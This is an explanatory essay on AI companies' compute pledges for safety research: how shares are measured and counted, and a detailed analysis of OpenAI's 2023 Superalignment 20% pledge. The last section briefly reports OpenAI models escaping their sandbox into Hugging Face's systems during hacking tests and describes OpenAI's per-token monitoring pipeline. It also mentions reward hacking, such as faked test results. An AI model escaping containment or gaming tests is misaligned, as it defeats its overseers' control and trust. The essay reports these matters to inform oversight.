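# Loopholes in pledges of compute for AI safety, and how such pledges are counted and verified

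## What a compute pledge promises and how compute is measured

A compute pledge is a public promise by an AI company to devote a stated amount or share of its computing power to a stated purpose, most often research on making AI systems safe. "Compute" means the processing that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. Companies use the same chips to train new models, run finished ones for customers, and carry out safety experiments. The research programme in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), for example, included deliberately training misaligned models (models whose aims differ from what their makers intend) to see whether the company's techniques would detect the misalignment.

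A pledge can promise a share of compute, a dollar amount of computing services, or a gift of money or equity. In that 2023 announcement, OpenAI pledged a share, 20% of "the compute we've secured to date." CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* (2026) describes a pledge of $250 million in computing services over five years. How much processing that buys depends on the hourly price the giver uses. A gift of money or equity, such as the 5% of its own shares in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026), can pay for salaries as well as chips, but someone must sell shares or borrow against them before they can fund experiments.

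Whether a company has kept a compute pledge depends on what it counts toward the pledge and on the base, the total it divides by. Two companies can move the same number of chips to the same kind of team and truthfully report quite different percentages.

### Why chips are scarce inside a company, and why researchers ask for a share

"Compute is the scarcest resource in AI," wrote OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). She believes OpenAI would have won customers and revenue faster if it had had more compute over the previous three years. Companies contract for large amounts of computing capacity years ahead, so a team that wants more chips this quarter mostly has to take them from another team at the same company.

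The economist Li Gan (2026) builds a model around this constraint in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A lab splits its chips among capability research (work that makes models more able), safety research and customers, so extra safety compute has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking chips from customers reduces their service, while taking them from capability research delays later advances. Either way the company gives up something it values, which makes a compute pledge meaningful but is also why a company might look for a way to meet one while giving up less.

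Recent proposals mostly express compute for safety as a share of a company's total rather than as a number of chips. A share adjusts for growth and allows comparison between labs of different sizes. Totals grow so fast that a number of chips that looks generous today may look trivial in two years, and people outside the company seldom know the total. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) asks for a quarter of compute once models reach a set score on an index of AI capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies regularly publish a percentage breakdown of all their compute.

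The share of compute a lab spends on safety is only a rough guide to its effort. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic cautions that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. A lab could therefore double its safety staff and barely change the percentage.

### Four measures of the same chips

The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. A company can count chip-hours from its own job logs. But an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one.

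Counting operations corrects for this. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that the chip stores in a fixed number of bits. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains that using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but lets the chip work faster. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a rated peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents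 in May 2026, and the documentation estimates OpenAI's at 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

Companies often disclose compute as electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts). The power per chip depends on which equipment is counted. An H100 alone has a rated draw of 700 watts. Epoch AI's figures come to 1,275 watts per chip with the rest of the server included, and 1,453 with the other computing equipment in the data centre. Cooling and electrical losses add more. A separate Epoch AI estimate cites an average ratio of 1.14 between total power and the power drawn by computing equipment in specialised AI data centres in 2023, which would take the H100 to about 1,656 watts. A percentage is unaffected by which equipment is counted, as long as the safety team's power and the base are measured the same way. If a company counted total power for the safety team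 but only the power drawn by computing equipment for the base, a true 20% would come out as 22.8%.

Accountants know dollars best, but spending depends on both the amount of compute and its price. Epoch AI notes that one-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, so the same budget bought more compute. Prices also differ between companies. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Measured by power, its compute at the end of that year was about 75% of OpenAI's, though this figure rests on an OpenAI memo to investors about a competitor, and Epoch AI treats it with some caution. The gap between the two percentages may come from cheaper chips, growth late in the year or differences in accounting, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes.

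A hypothetical cluster shows how the choice of measure affects a pledge. Suppose a company has 600 H100s and 400 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. Epoch AI rates a GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents and 2,090 watts. Assume an H100 costs $2 an hour and a GB200 costs $4. These prices are invented, although $2 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid per H100-equivalent in 2024. The company gives its safety team 200 chips.

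| Measure | Whole cluster | Share if the team gets 200 H100s | Share if the team gets 200 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, per hour | 1,000 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Operations, in H100-equivalents | 1,612 | 12.4% | 31.4% |
| Power of computing equipment | 1.71 MW | 17.0% | 24.5% |
| Dollars, per hour | $2,800 | 14.3% | 28.6% |

If the company pledged "20% of our compute", it can hand over 200 of its oldest chips and report that it kept the pledge, counting compute in chip-hours. To reach 20% counted in operations, it would need to hand over 323 H100s or 128 GB200s.

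A company may have a legitimate reason to give a team older chips. Friar describes OpenAI using premium chips to train frontier models and cheaper ones for high-volume work, and many safety experiments presumably run well on an H100. But the weights used to compare chips are open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents but acknowledges that rated operations leave out memory, the speed of access to it, and software. Epoch AI has since built a second index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on long tasks with a lot of text in memory. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that one GB300, a close relative of the GB200, equals eight H200s on that index. The H200 has the same rated 8-bit speed as the H100. If the invented cluster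 contained H200s and GB300s, with each GB300 counted as eight H200s, the team's 200 older chips would fall to 5.3% of the total.

The newer index is not definitive, because it describes one kind of work and, when Epoch AI tested it on a real model, a GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput. A pledge needs a weighting that the company fixes in advance and publishes. Dean and Larsen ask for this by including chip-conversion ratios in their proposed disclosure.

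### Capacity, allocation and use

The table assumes that every chip runs all the time, which real chips don't do. Capacity is what a company could run, and use is what it does run. Friar writes that at OpenAI each has at times been ahead of the other. Dean and Larsen want companies to report idle compute separately, including spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work. In their illustrative disclosure, idle compute is 7%.

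Other estimates of idleness are far higher, partly because they measure something else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that chips serving users run at 40% to 70% of their capacity, and that only 10% to 30% of China's total installed stock is operating at a given moment, after accounting for chips in reserve, in transit or between runs. The article calls these rates contested, but if similar rates hold at a company that makes a pledge, a share of its capacity would be much more compute than the same share of its use.

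A company allocates compute to a team by reserving chips or setting a quota for it, and the team consumes compute when its jobs run. Suppose the safety team in the invented cluster has a quota of 200 chips out of 1,000 but keeps them busy only 60% of the time, while everyone else runs at 90%. The team's allocation is 20% of chip-hours, but its share of consumption is 14.3% (120 chips' worth out of 840). The shortfall might be the team's own doing, since experiments come in bursts, or the company might keep interrupting the team's jobs to serve customers. It is impossible to tell which from the percentage alone. A team with no quota might also consume a good deal by using chips that others leave free at night, but it could not plan a long experiment around them.

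A company may also simply not provide the compute it pledged. Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the company never gave the team the compute it had promised.

### A stock at a date and a flow that grows

A compute pledge can refer to a stock (capacity on a given day) or a flow (chip-hours over a year). When a company grows quickly, the two kinds of pledge can differ greatly.

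Friar gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If another company grew at the same pace and pledged, at the end of the first year, a tenth of the compute it had then, it would owe 0.02 gigawatts. That would be 10% of its compute at the time of the pledge, about 3% a year later and about 1% the year after that. If it had instead pledged a tenth of whatever compute it had at any time, it would owe about 0.19 gigawatts by the end of the third year, nine and a half times as much.

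A stock of chips also has to be converted into a flow of chip-hours before anyone can use it, and the conversion is open to dispute. The invented cluster produces 8.76 million chip-hours a year if it runs without stopping. Suppose its owner promises "20% of our compute over four years". This could mean either 200 chips for the full four years, which is about 7 million chip-hours, or 20% of a single year's output spread over four years, which is a quarter as much.

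Even a pledge covering one calendar year needs to specify whether its base is the year's total or the rate at a particular date. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that by the end of December it was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year. The December rate would give a base over 40% larger than the year's total.

### The six parts of a pledge

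A complete pledge specifies who gives the compute, who receives it, how much is given and as a share of what total, over what period, for what purpose, and what evidence will show that the pledge was met. If any of these is left open, the company can interpret the pledge in a way that lets it comply by doing little.

It can be unclear whose compute a pledge covers, because cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and some also run the two companies' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this outside processing for Anthropic, which pays for it, and tries to exclude it for OpenAI, which did not; it thinks such choices may shift its estimates by 10% to 25%. A company could exclude outside processing from the total used to calculate its pledge, then count safety work that a partner paid for toward meeting it. A pledge to a named team is easier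 to check because the team can say whether it received the chips. No single team can confirm a pledge to "safety research across the company", and the company can satisfy it by adding up what existing teams already use. OpenAI's 2023 announcement had elements of both, since the company presented the compute alongside a new team and then said that it expected many teams to contribute.

The base is perhaps the easiest part to lose, even when a company states it. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers publish how they allocate compute. The company gave its own figures for one week in July, which Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). About 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety, or 12% for research that AI systems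 carried out themselves. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) gave the same figures as 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources", a base that would also include the chips serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, research with little or no benefit to capabilities takes 4% of all compute but 6% of research compute.

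If a pledge doesn't specify a period, a company can deliver late, when hardware is cheaper and the same number of operations costs less. The company also decides what counts as safety if the pledge doesn't specify a purpose. According to Soni, Anthropic classified compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Another company could count the same jobs as safety work and report a higher safety share without changing how it uses its compute.

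AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies have promised, argues that a lab should demonstrate that it is doing what it announced and should distinguish its plans from its binding commitments. To demonstrate this for a compute pledge, a company would need to provide at least its counted amount (what it reports as having gone to the promised purpose), the base, the measure and the weights between chips, along with records from which an outsider could recalculate the percentage.

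## OpenAI's 20% pledge: the base, the period and the recipient

OpenAI made the best-known compute pledge on July 5, 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment. The team was to find ways for people to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

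Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. People who knew the team's work said it had never received close to a fifth of the company's compute, while OpenAI said that summer that it was keeping its promise. Both statements could be true, depending on what the 20% was a share of, when the compute was due and who was supposed to get it.

### The wording of July 2023

The base is the most definite part of the pledge. "Secured to date" covers the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and perhaps compute it had contracted for, but nothing it secured later. The announcement gave no figure for this compute, so outsiders could not calculate 20% of it.

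The pledge's period has an end, but OpenAI did not say how much compute it would deliver by any earlier date. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview three weeks after the announcement, Leike gave mid-2027 as the deadline for solving the problem. The team planned first to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then to scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". This plan gave OpenAI some reason to deliver most of the compute late, since the team might need few chips in the first year and a great many in the last.

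OpenAI described the recipient in two ways. In the summary at the top of the announcement, it introduces the new team and, in the same sentence, dedicates the compute to "this effort", which a reader would naturally take to mean the team. Further down, it dedicates the compute to solving superintelligence alignment. It calls the team its main bet on basic research but expects many teams to contribute, including in scaling methods up to deployment. Under the second description, OpenAI could count chips that a product team used to scale up an alignment method. Counting all of its safety work would be harder to justify, because OpenAI describes the new team's work as additional to existing work on current models such as ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation and bias.

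People who followed the subject closely described the pledge differently. When Leike appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the host told listeners that a fifth of OpenAI's computational resources would go to a project Leike oversaw. Leike himself limited the base to compute "secured so far", but rephrased the recipient in mid-sentence, from "this effort" to the effort of aligning superintelligence. He omitted the limit on Twitter, where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* got the base right, with "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the four years sound like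 the period in which OpenAI would acquire the chips.

### What reached the team

Half a dozen people told Fortune that the team never received the promised compute (Kahn, 2024). The May 2024 article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team got its chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. The sources said that leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total compute was far below 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

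When a four-year pledge is budgeted quarterly, each quarter's allocation can look reasonable while the total ends up far too low, unless someone keeps a running total and carries each shortfall forward. One of Kahn's sources said there was never a clear metric for the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Without a schedule, the team could not show that OpenAI was behind in any particular quarter.

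Kahn's anonymous sources all said that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The team had then lost Sutskever, the only person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. Some of the sources had reason to be bitter, but speaking was also a risk, since employees who left OpenAI had to sign agreements under which they could lose their equity for criticising the company. Leike supported part of the account under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team was "sometimes" struggling for compute, though he gave no figures.

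In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger Zvi quotes its passage on the pledge in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

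The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's six, so the two articles may not be independent. They also measure the team's compute against different totals. Kahn's sources compared it with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's 1% to 2% is a share of "the company's compute", apparently at the time the team was using it. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker investigation, compares the 1% to 2% with a pledge of "a fifth of its computing power", which suggests that the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had promised, but the actual fraction depends on how much OpenAI's compute grew after July 2023.

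### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if so, what steps it was taking. If the answer was no, and only then, they asked what percentage safety research was getting. The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's article, but they left out the limit to compute secured by July 2023 and referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment.

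OpenAI answered yes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote on July 31 that the company had promised AI safety at least 20% of the compute "we had secured", over several years. He said OpenAI had always meant the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company, not one specific team, and that it continued to uphold the commitment. He didn't say how much compute OpenAI had delivered. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported the answer as a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, again without the limit to compute already secured.

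Altman repeated the commitment on social media the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described the post as reaffirming a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", which OpenAI could satisfy without providing any compute.

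| Statement | Share and base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% of compute "secured to date" | Next four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' letter, July 2024 | 20% of "its computing resources" | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | At least 20% of resources "we had secured" | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
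| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | None given | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

Only some of these changes favour OpenAI. Taken literally, the pledge in Altman's post covers a fifth of all the company's compute, which by 2024 was far more than a fifth of what it had in July 2023. But Altman introduced the pledge as something OpenAI had said the previous July, so the company could claim that the original, smaller base still applied. The wider purpose helps OpenAI because it lets the company count work it was already doing in 2023.

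Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, described Kwon's claim about the original intention as gaslighting. As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. He also thought the letter was close to the most misleading way to say that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023 and that OpenAI did not have to deliver it until 2027.

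He later corrected himself about the recipient, writing that the announcement promised compute for superintelligence alignment, not specifically for the Superalignment team. In his view, that still excluded the work of the post-training team (which turns a raw model into a usable product) and the near-term work of OpenAI's other safety teams. He maintained that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment because it had refused the team compute and given it no plan for when the compute would come.

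The correction seems right. Kwon could fairly say in OpenAI's defence that the pledge was never for one team alone, because OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement does not support his other change, which widened the pledge's purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. How much that change matters depends on what OpenAI classes as safety work.

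### How much compute OpenAI owed

The table uses Friar's capacity figures (0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025) to estimate roughly how large the pledge would be under each competing interpretation. It treats each figure as the capacity for the whole year.

| Interpretation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of 2023 capacity, running for all four years | 0.04 GW (20% of the year's total) | 0.04 GW (6.7%) | 0.04 GW (2.1%) |
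| A fifth of one year's output at 2023 capacity, spread evenly over four years | 0.01 GW (5%) | 0.01 GW (1.7%) | 0.01 GW (0.5%) |
| A fifth of all compute in each year | 0.04 GW (20%) | 0.12 GW (20%) | 0.38 GW (20%) |

The top row treats the secured compute as a stock of machines, which matches the "20% each year" that Kahn's source described. The middle row treats it as one year's flow of processing, which matches the same source's "5% a year". The bottom row shows what someone would expect after reading only Altman's post or the senators' letter. By 2025, this is 38 times as much compute as in the middle row.

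The top row seems the most natural interpretation of the announcement. A company that has secured compute has usually secured the use of machines for some years, so "20% of the compute" suggests a fifth of the machines. The New Yorker's description of the pledged compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars also supports this reading. With cooling and electrical losses included, 0.04 gigawatts would power about 24,000 H100s. At roughly the 2023 and 2024 market rate of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, renting them would cost between $420 million and $635 million a year, or between $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion over four years. A fifth of a single year's compute would therefore be worth less than a billion dollars. This is only a plausibility check, because OpenAI also had older chips in 2023 and its prices may have differed from market rates.

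The reported 1% to 2% comes to between 2 and 4 megawatts at 2023 capacity, and between 6 and 12 at 2024 capacity. If the pledge meant a fifth of 2023 capacity, the team was due 40 megawatts and was far short in both years. Under the narrowest interpretation, a fifth of one year's output spread over four years, it was due only 10 megawatts. The team would still have been well short in 2023, but it might have been getting about the right amount in the first months of 2024. The reported share therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was behind schedule for the whole period.

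The age of the chips makes OpenAI's position somewhat worse. It is unclear whether the four people were counting chips, power or computing operations. If they were counting chips or power, a team on the oldest cluster had a smaller share of the company's computing operations than 1% to 2%. Some alignment experiments may have run well on old chips, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

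OpenAI could also argue that the team was too small to use the full amount, though Kahn's sources say leadership was refusing the team's requests for more compute. About 25 people were left when the team closed, so 24,000 H100s would have been nearly a thousand each, and a new team plausibly could not have kept that many chips busy in its first year. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had been granting the requests and the team had run out of experiments to propose.

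### How far the capacity figures can be trusted

Friar gives one number for each year without saying when in the year it applies, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much capacity the company had on July 5, 2023, when it made the pledge. If it had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year, and capacity was tripling annually, then it had about 0.12 gigawatts at the time of the pledge. A fifth of that is about 0.023 gigawatts, a little over half the amount in the table.

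The word "secured" could also make the pledge larger, because OpenAI may already have had contracts by July 2023 for capacity that did not yet exist. If those contracts covered everything it was running in 2024, the base would be 0.6 gigawatts and the pledge 0.12 gigawatts, which is 6.3% of its 2025 capacity instead of 2.1%. If they covered most of what OpenAI expected to run until 2027, the pledge would be close to a fifth of all its compute over the four years, excluding growth it had not planned for. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the total it had in mind when it wrote "secured to date".

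Power is also an imperfect measure of operations. By Epoch AI's ratings, a GB200 does about 1.5 times as many operations per watt as an H100. If the pledged 0.04 gigawatts consisted of H100s and the rest of OpenAI's 2025 fleet of GB200s, the 2.1% share of power would be about 1.4% of operations. The real fleet was more mixed. If OpenAI had replaced the pledged H100s with GB200s and kept the power constant, alignment researchers would have had about 50% more operations. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it would upgrade the pledged fifth.

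None of this changes the ranking of the interpretations, but it means that the megawatt figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and that the finding about early 2024 could easily change. If OpenAI's July 2023 base was three times as large as assumed here, the evenly spread instalment would be 30 megawatts and the team would have been well behind on every interpretation.

### Whether OpenAI has broken the pledge

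If OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it broke the promise. The team closed with more than three of the four years left, and everyone who has described its resources puts them far below 20%. OpenAI can't make up the shortfall later, because the team no longer exists. Many people at the time, apparently including some inside OpenAI, thought the compute was for the team. In the fuller sentence of the announcement, however, OpenAI pledged the compute to work on a problem, which a company can continue after reassigning the people.

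If OpenAI pledged to run a fifth of its 2023 capacity on superintelligence alignment across the company from the start, it very probably fell behind in the first year. If the team's share was 2 to 4 megawatts in 2023, other teams would have had to use the remaining 36 to 38 on the same problem. No one has reported alignment work on that scale outside the team, and Stein-Perlman wrote that the team's shortfall was not due to other safety work needing the chips. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much compute other teams used for alignment.

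If only the total by July 2027 matters, nobody can call the pledge broken before then. OpenAI has also grown so much that it could catch up quickly. A fifth of one year's compute at its 2023 capacity equals less than eight days at its 2025 capacity, and a fifth of 2023 capacity for four full years equals about 31 days. OpenAI could have ignored the pledge for three years and still met it in the fourth by giving alignment researchers all its chips for a month, or a twelfth of them for a year.

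If the pledge has the wider purpose Kwon described, OpenAI may already have met its narrowest version. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's capacity could have produced about 2.6 gigawatt-years of computing between July 2023 and the end of 2025 (a gigawatt-year is one gigawatt running for a year). The narrowest version requires 0.04 gigawatt-years, or about 1.5% of that. If all of OpenAI's safety work together used that share of its compute, the company could say it had delivered its 20% ahead of time. The version based on a fifth of the machines would require about 6%.

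Murati's reported remark suggests that OpenAI meant more than this. A commitment of 5% of compute in the first year, falling to half a percent by the third, would have been quite realistic for a company that was tripling in size. Her remark makes more sense if executives understood the pledge as a fifth of the chips, starting more or less immediately, and then decided that they couldn't spare them. It is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from a second-hand account of a private conversation. Leike told the New Yorker that the announcement was "a pretty effective retention tool", so he evidently also thought that staff had taken it to mean something substantial.

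The strongest complaint against OpenAI before July 2027 is probably the one Stein-Perlman eventually made, that the company announced a large number, let people believe the larger interpretations of it, and gave the researchers who relied on it neither the compute nor a date for receiving it. The criticism is fair even if OpenAI eventually delivers every chip-hour the pledge's wording requires. Whether the pledge is legally enforceable is a separate question.

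The dispute may not end in July 2027 either, because OpenAI's announcement said four years but Kwon's letter said "a multi-year period", which has no end date. OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting of the pledge since, and its 2026 statements about safety have been about other things. The roughly 20% in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is the extra compute that new monitoring requires, and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. In September 2026 Altman acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (written arguments that a training run is safe enough to start) slow development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In a later post, covered in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that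 developers prove their safeguards adequate before their models pass successive capability thresholds. They suggested basing common standards on measures of how capable a model is and how well people can monitor it.

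## What counts as safety work

When Jason Kwon told the senators that OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered AI safety across the company, he did not say which work that included. AI companies use the word "safety" for many things. OpenAI's *Safety at every step*, written for the general public, starts with teaching models right from wrong, filtering harmful content and "responding with empathy". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, OpenAI described safety measures as part of its development process from the outset. On that view, almost every training job includes some safety work, and the company has to decide how much of each job it may count.

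### A narrow and a wide meaning

The narrowest definition of safety compute that seems defensible is compute for research into making AI systems safe that does little to make them more capable. This is close to what Dean and Larsen call "non-capabilities R&D". They count work with any capability benefit as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't count work that greatly improves its models as non-capabilities R&D.

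The broadest defensible definition of safety compute is all the compute a company would save if it stopped trying to prevent its systems from causing harm. It includes product filters, monitoring and pre-release tests, but excludes most ordinary training, which the company would run anyway.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute (all figures here are invented). It uses 83 to serve customers and to do research and training that nobody would call safety work. People could disagree about whether the other 17 count as safety work.

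| Work | Units used | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard dangerous-capability tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training to follow instructions | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Filters on the product | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring the company's own agents | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 14 |

The company can report 3% or 14% without moving a chip.

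Even alignment research, the easiest row to classify, overlaps with capabilities work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, grew largely out of safety research and became a standard step in making chatbots usable. A current example is the effort in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) against "reward hacking", in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers intended. A coding model that stops faking its test results is both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen's rule would count this work as capabilities research. That seems harsh, since it may exclude some of the most useful safety work, but it gives companies little reason to relabel their product research.

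Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has the same problem when its findings help engineers train models more efficiently. Otherwise it belongs in the narrow count.

Dangerous-capability tests check, for instance, whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. Designing a new test is research, but running the standard set on every new model is closer to certification, because the company needs the results before it can sell the model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The law also requires some safety work, and OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's and the EU's rules. If a company counts legally required tests toward a voluntary pledge, that part of the pledge commits it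 to nothing new.

Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell as well as easier to control, so the wide count includes only the extra training that aims to prevent harm, such as teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. In the table, this is a quarter of the training, but a real company would struggle to work out the fraction because one training run usually serves both commercial and safety aims.

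Product filters are easier to measure because they run as separate programs. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, filters that check for misuse take 4% of all compute, the same share as non-capabilities research. A company with those figures could double its reported safety share, from 4% to 8%, by counting the filters as well as the research.

Security keeps outsiders from stealing a model and keeps the model from reaching systems it shouldn't. A company would pay for much of this anyway to protect its trade secrets. Much of the cost has been engineers' time, but OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon and is already investing in having its models continuously attack its own defences. Security could then use far more compute, and a company that counts it as safety work would report a larger share of its compute going to safety.

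### The 20% monitoring overhead

The last row of the table has become the most important in practice. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Constantin names this breach as one of two events that led OpenAI to pause some training that summer. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring.

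In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

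OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between workloads. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, which is running a model to produce output, as the model attempts tasks. It then uses more compute to adjust the model based on the results. The 20% is a share of the inference compute only, not the compute used for adjustment, and applies only where inference is monitored. In August, monitoring covered reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one OpenAI calls Sol, plus all tool use by a newer model, Astra.

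The 20% figure compares monitoring compute with the compute being monitored, but it is easy to mistake for a share of the company's total compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* equates it with a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even a cluster that ran only monitored inference would use 20 units of compute on monitoring for every 100 units of inference, or 16.7% of its total.

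For a whole company the share is smaller. If *m* is monitored inference as a fraction of all compute other than monitoring, then monitoring takes 0.2*m* / (1 + 0.2*m*) of the total. Epoch AI estimates, partly from projected figures, that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion of its roughly $6 billion compute budget on inference in 2024. If OpenAI had monitored all of that inference at a 20% overhead, *m* would have been 0.3 and monitoring would have taken 5.7% of the enlarged budget. By November 2026, OpenAI's monitoring had spread to most internal and external deployment settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), though the August estimate may not hold for all of them.

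A company that pledged 20% of its current compute to safety could therefore get at most 16.7 of those 20 percentage points from monitoring at this rate. Product filters might supply most of the rest, so the company could reach or nearly reach its target without running any experiments.

A pledge with a fixed base, such as OpenAI's 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, is far easier to fill. On Sarah Friar's capacity figures, a fifth of 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts. Monitoring uses that much once 0.2 gigawatts of chips are doing monitored inference, and the monitoring and inference together take about 13% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 machines, that much monitoring would match the amount due each year but would not make up for earlier years. If it meant only a fifth of one year's output, twelve months of monitoring would satisfy it in full.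 OpenAI's August statement does not mention the 2023 pledge, and nothing suggests that the company has counted monitoring toward it, although Kwon's wording would allow it to.

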